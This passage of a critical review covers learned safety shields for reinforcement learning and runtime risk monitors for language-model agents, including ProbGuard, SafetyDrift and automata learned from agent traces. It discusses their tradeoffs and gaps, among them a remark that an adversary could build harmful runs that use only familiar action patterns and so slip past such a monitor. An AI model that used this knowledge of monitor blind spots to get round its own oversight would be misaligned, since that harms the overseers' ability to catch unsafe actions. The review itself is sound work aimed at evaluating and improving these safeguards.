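The maps come in three shapes, each in eight sizes. In the zigzag maps, pits lie alternately along the top and bottom edges, and the straight route to the goal crosses slippery tiles next to them. In the slippery-shortcut maps, the agent can save steps by crossing slippery tiles near pits, where the chance of slipping decreases with distance from the pit. In the wall maps, walls and pits block the short routes, and few tiles are slippery. The agent gains 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for falling into a pit, which ends the episode, and loses half a point for each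 step. Some maps also have intermediate goals worth 20 points.

After every 1,000 training episodes, Tappler and colleagues ran the current agent for 1,000 more episodes without random steps and averaged its total reward per episode. They repeated each experiment 30 times and used a shield horizon of $h=2$ and a threshold of $\lambda=0.95$ in all of them.

| Shape | Three smallest maps | Five larger maps |
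|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | No difference | Shield better on average, with wide variation |
| Slippery shortcuts | Hardly any difference | Hardly any difference |
| Walls | Hardly any difference | Shield better, with less variation |

On the fourth-smallest zigzag map, the shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes and had a positive average reward after about 10,000. The unshielded agents needed about twice as many episodes to start reaching the goal and about 15,000 for a positive average reward. After first reaching the goal, though, the unshielded agents learned to reach it reliably in about 1,000 episodes, compared with 3,000 for the shielded agents. On the two largest zigzag maps, the unshielded agents still did not reach the goal consistently after 30,000 episodes.

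The result was strongest on the largest wall map, where the shielded agents consistently reached the goal in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes. The unshielded agents had not found a consistently good route by the end of training. Shielding also considerably reduced the number of falls.

On the largest zigzag map, by contrast, the number of falls still differed widely between repetitions at the end. Tappler and colleagues suspect that some learned models did not capture enough of the safety-relevant behaviour, and they leave a closer look to future work. This fits IOAlergia's tendency to merge tiles that look alike, which can make the estimated risk wrong. Such errors do the most harm when the agent has to walk past pits on slippery ground, as it does on a zigzag map.

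The conclusion that learned shields speed up learning "in most cases" is too strong, since the paper describes no advantage on 14 of the 24 maps. It holds for the larger maps of two shapes.

The average reward starts at about −100, which Tappler and colleagues interpret as a sign that the agents repeatedly fall into pits. But an agent that wanders for 200 steps without falling or reaching the goal also ends up at −100, because it loses half a point per step. The reward alone therefore does not distinguish the two cases. The separate graphs of falls are better evidence, and Tappler and colleagues report that falls decrease at about the same time as the reward rises.

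### Why the shield helped only on larger maps

Tappler and colleagues looked for an explanation in the size of the learned models, comparing the number of states in the learned MDP with the number of tiles on the wall maps. The learned models generally grew during training as more data came in. On the three smallest maps, the final model had slightly more states than the map had tiles. From the fourth size upwards, the model had fewer states than the map had tiles, and the shield helped, with a greater benefit when the difference was larger.

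If the model has fewer states than the map has tiles, some states must represent several tiles, so a fall on one of these tiles is also evidence of danger on the others. A model with as many states as tiles lacks this advantage over the agent's table. Tappler and colleagues hope that the advantage will extend to larger environments, where the agent might process high-resolution images while the safety-relevant part remains small.

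But the evidence for it is thin. They report the sizes only for the wall maps, and larger maps differ in other ways too, including how dangerous exploration is. Suppose an unshielded agent takes a random step 40% of the time. On ground that isn't slippery, it then has about a 10% chance of stepping into a pit each time it stands next to one, since one random step in four goes in that direction. If its route passes ten such tiles, it survives them all in only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of its attempts, even if every deliberate step is right. With three such tiles, the figure is 73%. An agent on a large map therefore seldom gets far enough to find the goal. A shield that has learned to recognize pits would prevent these random falls whether the model had more states than the map or fewer.

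This would also explain why the shield made no difference on the slippery-shortcut maps, even as the maps grew larger. According to Tappler and colleagues, the pits there may lie farther from the best routes than on the zigzag maps, and the agents found safe paths without the shield.

A further doubt concerns the observation function, which includes whether a pit adjoins the tile and on which side. A designer with that sensor could write the rule "never step towards a neighbouring pit" without learning a model. Automata learning is needed only to estimate the probability of slipping on each kind of terrain and the danger two steps ahead. The wall maps, where the shield's benefit was most consistent, have few slippery tiles, and Tappler and colleagues say that the models there need not be as accurate about probabilities. The results varied more on the zigzag maps, where the probabilities matter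 more. Much of the benefit could therefore have come from the pit sensor. Comparing the shield with the simple rule, or with an unshielded agent given the same sensor, would have settled this.

The shield also stayed on when the shielded agents were tested, so the results don't show how safely those agents would behave without it.

### Accidents as training data

Both methods learn about a danger only after the agent has encountered it or something the model treats as similar. On the fourth-smallest zigzag map of Tappler and colleagues, the agents began to reach the goal only after the program had built seven shields.

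The value of reducing accidents depends on how serious they are. In a simulator, an accident wastes only a fraction of a second, and the designer often already has the model or could sample the simulator directly. On a real machine, the first crash may end the experiment. The method is most useful between these extremes, where accidents are tolerable but take effort to recover from, as with a small robot that somebody has to pick up each time it falls. For such a robot, a reduction from 1,884 accidents to 177 would help a lot, while one from 6,996 to 5,623 would hardly change the decision to train it elsewhere.

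With either method, a designer could also use existing traces, such as those from an older controller or a careful human operator, to learn the first model. Neither study tried this.

### Later work with the true model as a yardstick

Four searches of arXiv in 2026 found no replication of either 2022 study. The closest successor is by Brorholt and colleagues, who run almost the same loop as Tappler and colleagues but learn only the probabilities, so their experiments can't show whether state merging works. They repeated every configuration 100 times and included a comparison with an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities, which both 2022 studies lack.

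The five environments have between 202 and 2,000 states. In one, an aircraft has to keep its distance from a second aircraft that changes altitude at random. In another, an ant has to get around a predator on ground that slides towards the predator. The standard settings were a horizon of 100 steps, a risk limit of 5% and a new shield after every 1,000 episodes. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as the oracle, and the unshielded agent was generally less safe despite heavy penalties. This suggests that once the states are right, a moderate amount of ordinary training data provides most of the safety benefit.

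The aircraft task was harder because learning how the other plane moves took more data than learning about a fixed obstacle. For most of the training, the shield found no action within the 5% limit and fell back on the safest ones available. The trained agent still had an accident in 8.3% of its episodes. GridWorld, where the RPNI shield did poorly, also has a second robot that moves at random.

Brorholt and colleagues also found that a shield can block the exploration that would correct it. With plain point estimates of the probabilities, which IOAlergia also produces, the ant almost never left the area around its starting position. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield in its random steps, which make up 5% of the total. In two environments, this led to better routes that agents never found when they stayed within the shield during exploration. However, it also means that the agent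 takes some steps the shield classifies as dangerous. Tappler and colleagues kept the shield on during random steps but treated untried actions as harmless, so their agent could try each action at least once.

The results also depended on two settings for which Tappler and colleagues used a single value each. The first is the time between new shields, and the best choice differed between environments:

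| Episodes between new shields | Ant: reward | Ant: unsafe episodes | Sinkholes: reward | Sinkholes: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −10.74 | 9.7% | 78.71 | 5.4% |
| 500 | −10.46 | 11.0% | 84.78 | 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.27 | 4.5% | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| 2,000 | 6.06 | 4.0% | 57.93 | 3.6% |

In the sinkhole environment, the agent collects rewards on a map with holes and sometimes slips in a random direction. Frequent shield updates increased its reward there but ruined the ant's training, perhaps partly because a new shield changes which actions the agent may take, so the agent must adapt to what is in effect a new environment. Brorholt and colleagues saw the reward drop after the first update in three of the five environments and then recover.

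The other setting is the horizon. It had little effect in the sinkhole environment, where 3.3% to 3.9% of episodes were unsafe at every horizon from 6 to 200 steps. This supports choosing $h=2$ for maps with pits, where the agent can usually step back. The horizon had a large effect in an environment where the agent flies past checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. Increasing the horizon from 6 to 100 steps reduced the share of the trained agent's episodes that ended in a violation from 47.1% to 4.0%, but it also reduced the reward from 24.6 to 8.3. In another environment, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip, then follows its choice for 100 steps. With a horizon of 75 steps or less, it took the risky road and had an accident in 40% of its episodes. With a horizon of 100 steps, it took the safe road and had no accidents.

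*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also includes a shield built from the true model. As the amount of data grew, agents using the paper's interval shields earned nearly as much reward as agents using the true-model shield. The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state. An agent on a slippery map cannot collect samples so evenly, because it visits the tiles along its usual route thousands of times and those beside a distant pit perhaps a handful of times.

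## Evidence from deep reinforcement learning and language-model agents

In the 2022 shield experiments, people had reduced each environment to a few discrete observations before learning began. Many environments don't come with such a short list of observations. For example, a rocket's height and speed are real numbers, and an office assistant reads and writes text. Researchers have built finite models for both kinds of environment, mostly to guide an agent to its goal or to predict its failures. None of the automata learned by state merging in this section served as a shield.

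### Learned states as memory

The vending machine described earlier comes from a paper in which Muškardin and colleagues use IOAlergia to give an agent a memory. Their agent uses tabular Q-learning, with observations in place of states. If nine positions in a room all return the same room number, they share one row of the table. The method therefore tracks each run in the learned MDP, as a shield does, and keeps a separate row for each combination of observation and model state.

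When a run takes a step that the model lacks, the program keeps the last known state and sets a flag. The agent can then learn separate values for runs that have left the model at that point. Each newly learned model has new states, so the program empties the value table and refills it by replaying all stored runs. Late in training, the program can stop relearning the model and improve only the table.

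Muškardin and colleagues compared the method with six deep reinforcement-learning agents. Three received the last five observations as input, and the other three used recurrent neural networks, which carry information from step to step. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal and the number of training episodes.

| Environment | Difficulty | Shortest route | Q-learning with learned MDP | Best deep agent |
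|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeWorld | Agent observes only the room number | 12 | 12 steps, 3,000 episodes | 12 steps, 1,000 episodes |
| ConfusingOfficeWorld | Diagonally opposite rooms share a number | 12 | 18 steps, 16,000 episodes | No solution in 30,000 |
| GravityDomain | Agent is often pulled down until it finds a switch | 18 | 18 steps, 2,000 episodes | 75 steps, 30,000 episodes |
| ThinMaze | Agent observes only walls it hits and the goal | 20 | 32 steps, 27,000 episodes | No solution in 30,000 |

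These results show that state merging can find hidden states that matter for a decision. They are the best runs of each method, so they don't measure how often a method fails. The environments are also tiny, and ThinMaze still took 27,000 episodes. The paper proves that the agent's policy becomes optimal in the limit if the environment has finitely many beliefs.

Wrong merges do less harm here than in a shield. The model only supplies labels for situations, and the values in the table come from real rewards. If IOAlergia wrongly merges two positions, the agent loses some reward there but still learns from what happens. A shield computes its decisions from the model's probabilities, which wrong merges can distort.

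### Clustering continuous states

IOAlergia merges only nodes with equal labels, and states made of real numbers almost never repeat, so nothing can merge. Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, estimate that learning directly from their data would have produced models with 210,000 to 560,000 states. Their method, CASTLE, first turns the numbers into a few hundred labels:

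1. Record 2,500 episodes of an agent that has already been trained by deep reinforcement learning.
2. Reduce the number of dimensions, if there are many. An automatic version uses linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions that best separate states where the agent chose different actions. In a manual version, the designer proposes features and checks that a small decision tree can predict the agent's actions from them about as well as from the full state.
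3. Group the reduced states into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres.
4. Label each state with its cluster, and mark starting states, goals and failures. Then run IOAlergia on the resulting traces.
5. Compute the policy that is most likely to reach the goal in the learned MDP, run it for 50 episodes, add the new traces and learn again. Repeat this 25 times, or 15 times in the easiest task.

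IOAlergia can still split a cluster into several states if their futures differ. The final models have between 1.4 and 2.2 states per cluster.

The four tasks are standard benchmarks. The agent must swing a two-link pendulum up to a given height in Acrobot, land a rocket on a pad in Lunar Lander, drive a car up a hill in Mountain Car, and balance a pole in Cartpole.

| Task | Clusters | States in the model | Result |
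|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, manual features | 256 | 472 | 42% reach the height within 100 steps, 82% within 130 |
| Acrobot, automatic features | 256 | 482 | 4% within 100 steps, 35% within 130 |
| Lunar Lander, manual features | 512 | 1,122 | 81% land successfully |
| Lunar Lander, automatic features | 512 | 1,100 | 35% land successfully |
| Mountain Car | 256 | 363 | Mean reward −136, against −110 for the recorded agent |
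| Cartpole | 128 | 213 | Mean reward 195, the usual standard for solving the task |

A model with about a thousand states can capture enough of a rocket's behaviour to land it. The Lander policy that used manually chosen features earned more reward than two of the three deep agents. The choice of features mattered far more than the size of the model. With automatic features, the Lander model had almost as many states but led to fewer than half as many landings. More clusters generally gave better policies, but learning was slower.

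Tappler and colleagues used these models to guide policies, and mention monitoring for unsafe behaviour only as future work. They report that the landers that failed to land hovered near the pad without crashing. But a shield, unlike a policy, needs a model that is accurate in every state the agent may reach.

The method would also need changes before it could support a shield. Its automatic features separate states by what the recorded agent did rather than by how dangerous the states are. Suppose the agent fires the main engine both at a safe height and at one where it is already too late to brake. Linear discriminant analysis is not designed to separate these heights, and if they share a cluster, the learner has to distinguish them by their history. The recordings also come from successful agents, so they may contain few crashes.

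One part of CASTLE could directly help a shield handle observations that its model didn't predict. The 2022 shield had no rule for these, whereas CASTLE keeps up to four candidate states and weights each by how close its cluster is to the real state. These weights measure distance, not probability, so a risk computed from them would come without a guarantee.

Each state in these tasks consists of two to eight numbers. The closest evidence for images is still the study by Waga and colleagues, who wrote the pixel detectors by hand.

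### Language-model agents and their states

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as sending an email or running a command. The states of its environment are hard to define. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) argues that a text environment cannot supply them, because the same situation has endless valid descriptions and the goal determines which one is useful. *AgentAssay* (2026) concludes that building an explicit model for the model checker PRISM is infeasible for such agents, and uses statistical testing instead.

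Researchers who build Markov models mostly define the states by hand. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, describes each situation by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. An expert also lists which changes between states are possible. The program then counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state in 30 recorded runs per task.

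The result is a Markov chain, from which PRISM computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold $\theta$, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt so that it can reconsider. A Markov chain has no actions to rank, so ProbGuard cannot choose a safer one as a shield would. For this reason, *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) models language-model agents with an MDP, in which the next safety state depends on the action as well as the current state.

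Unlike IOAlergia, ProbGuard, in the household robot experiments, adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible. If a state has ten recorded steps, all to the same successor, and the expert lists three possible successors, the other two each get a probability of 1/13. A danger that never occurred in the log therefore still gets a nonzero probability if the expert lists it. This also causes false alarms. If a run passes through ten such states, each with one unsafe unseen successor, the predicted risk is 55%, although no recorded run went wrong.

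*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Twelve rules set the level based on the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Reading credentials raises the level to "elevated", and an irreversible network action after that raises it to "violated". The paper estimates a Markov chain from 285 runs with 2,375 steps in total.

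*Automata from Agent Traces*, whose comparison of RPNI and Alergia appeared earlier, is the exception that merges states. It builds a prefix tree and merges all nodes reached by the same type of action, such as a search or an edit. The resulting automata have 7 to 43 states across its twelve data sets. But the rule ignores what happens afterwards, so each state records only the last action. An agent that has just opened a draft email is in the same state whether or not it read a password file ten steps before. The method also drops most transitions that occur only once in the log, so a safety model built this way could lose an accident that was recorded only once.

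*DreamGuard* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a finite-state model. The network encodes the run so far and the proposed action, estimates the risk, and allows, holds or blocks the action. Nobody has to define the states, but there is no finite graph on which a model checker could compute a probability.

### The guarantee for ProbGuard and its price

ProbGuard comes with a theorem that, with enough data, the predicted probability of staying safe is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof bounds the error of each transition probability, then multiplies this bound by a conditioning number, which measures how much small errors in single steps can change the long-run result. The amount of data needed grows with the square of this number.

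For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs each. In a driving-simulator test, the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of control cycles, which raises the conditioning number to between 10 million and 100 million. Wang and colleagues therefore use plain frequencies there, which reduces the number of runs needed to between 185 and 1,016. The resulting guarantee covers only the one property checked and treats transitions that never occurred as impossible.

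The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, so neither guarantee applies to the models tested. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and present the results as practical evidence. If 30 independent runs contain no accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence.

Even with enough runs, the theorem holds only if the hand-written state contains everything relevant to the future. Wang and colleagues note that the guarantee does not cover a badly chosen set of questions. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran a statistical test of this assumption on their own five levels and rejected it. The current level alone predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the last three levels.

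### Fewer accidents, fewer finished tasks

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model released in 2024. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and 59.38% completed the task. The last two columns compare each setting with these figures.

| Response to a warning | Threshold $\theta$ | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Unsafe runs avoided | Completed runs lost |
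|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

A monitor that stopped runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completed runs by the same share. ProbGuard's stopping mode does better, but at the strictest setting it prevents 94% of the unsafe runs and loses 82% of the completed ones. Warning the agent gives a much better tradeoff. It is unclear how much of the warnings' benefit comes from the Markov chain, since the experiment had no control group that received a general safety reminder.

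ProbGuard predicted every violation in seven scenarios in the driving simulator, whose controller is not a language model. The best-known figure, a warning 38.66 seconds ahead, comes from $\theta=0.7$, where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. At $\theta=0.3$ it raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios it gave less than a second of warning before the violation.

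Dhodapkar and Pishori measured how well their monitor predicted violations, but not task completion. On 72 test runs, it detected 94.7% of violations an average of 3.7 steps ahead and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations, with a false-alarm rate of 38.2%.

Most of this success may come from knowing the type of task. The monitor uses a separate chain for each of four categories, and the categories differ enormously:

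| Category | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

Flagging every run in the top two categories before the agent acts would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and falsely flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%), practically the same rates as the monitor's. The chain improves the timing, because the monitor raises the alarm only after the agent has reached a risky state.

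The labels are also rough. Sending an email after reading sensitive data counts as a violation even if the agent removed the sensitive parts, because the rules don't cover the email's content. This may explain why every communication task ended in a violation.

When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all four categories, the chain's estimated risk of a violation within five steps was 46.3% from a "mild" state and only 29.5% from a "critical" one. The mild states came mostly from communication tasks, where violations are common. Pooling the categories has the same effect as merging the robot's wet and dry edges.

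*Automata from Agent Traces* tests how much ProbGuard depends on its hand-written questions. It reimplements ProbGuard with the agent's last action as the state and uses it to predict which runs will fail at their task. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. This version averaged 0.641 on five data sets, even with the best of 20 settings reported for each. A classifier that also used message lengths, error rates and other features of each state reached 0.817. The test covers task failures, not safety violations, but it suggests that much of ProbGuard's strength comes from the expert who writes the questions.

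### When the agent or its tasks change

A fixed set of recorded runs can show how often the agent ran into safety problems on those tasks, and a held-out part of the set can show whether a monitor would have predicted them. The type of model partly determines how well the result applies to another agent.

A Markov chain combines the agent's action choices with the environment's behaviour. Suppose the robot's log comes from a controller that turns left nine times out of ten and then always crosses. The risk at the first crossing is $0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.30=0.048$. If an update makes the robot turn right half the time, the true risk rises to 0.16, but a chain learned from the old log still gives 0.048. An MDP with separate edge states would still be correct, because it stores the risk of each action separately from how often the agent chooses it. ProbGuard's warnings have a similar effect,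 since they are meant to change the behaviour from which the chain was learned.

Some evidence suggests that a chain's structure carries over to a different language model better than its risk estimates do. On three sets of customer-service tasks, one automaton built from the runs of four language models could follow every run of each model. Failure predictors trained on one model's runs scored 0.877 on average on that model's runs and 0.786 on another model's. Dhodapkar and Pishori found similar violation rates for a second model, but they had only 19 runs and both models came from the same company.

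New tasks are a bigger problem. When *Automata from Agent Traces* replays runs from one data set on an automaton built from another, the automaton follows at most about half of the steps before it reaches an action it has no transition for. A missing transition is easy to detect, and a designer could treat it as a reason to stop the agent. But a run can also be harmful while using only familiar pairs of successive actions, and the paper acknowledges that an adversary could construct such runs.

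The test results for both monitors provide little evidence about new tasks. Wang and colleagues learn a separate chain for each household task, so a new task needs new runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori split their data by run rather than by task, and with about nine runs for each of the 40 tasks, nearly every test run must repeat a task from the training set. Leaving whole tasks out of training would show whether the risk levels carry over to new tasks, and leaving out a whole category would show what the monitor does when it has no chain for the task.
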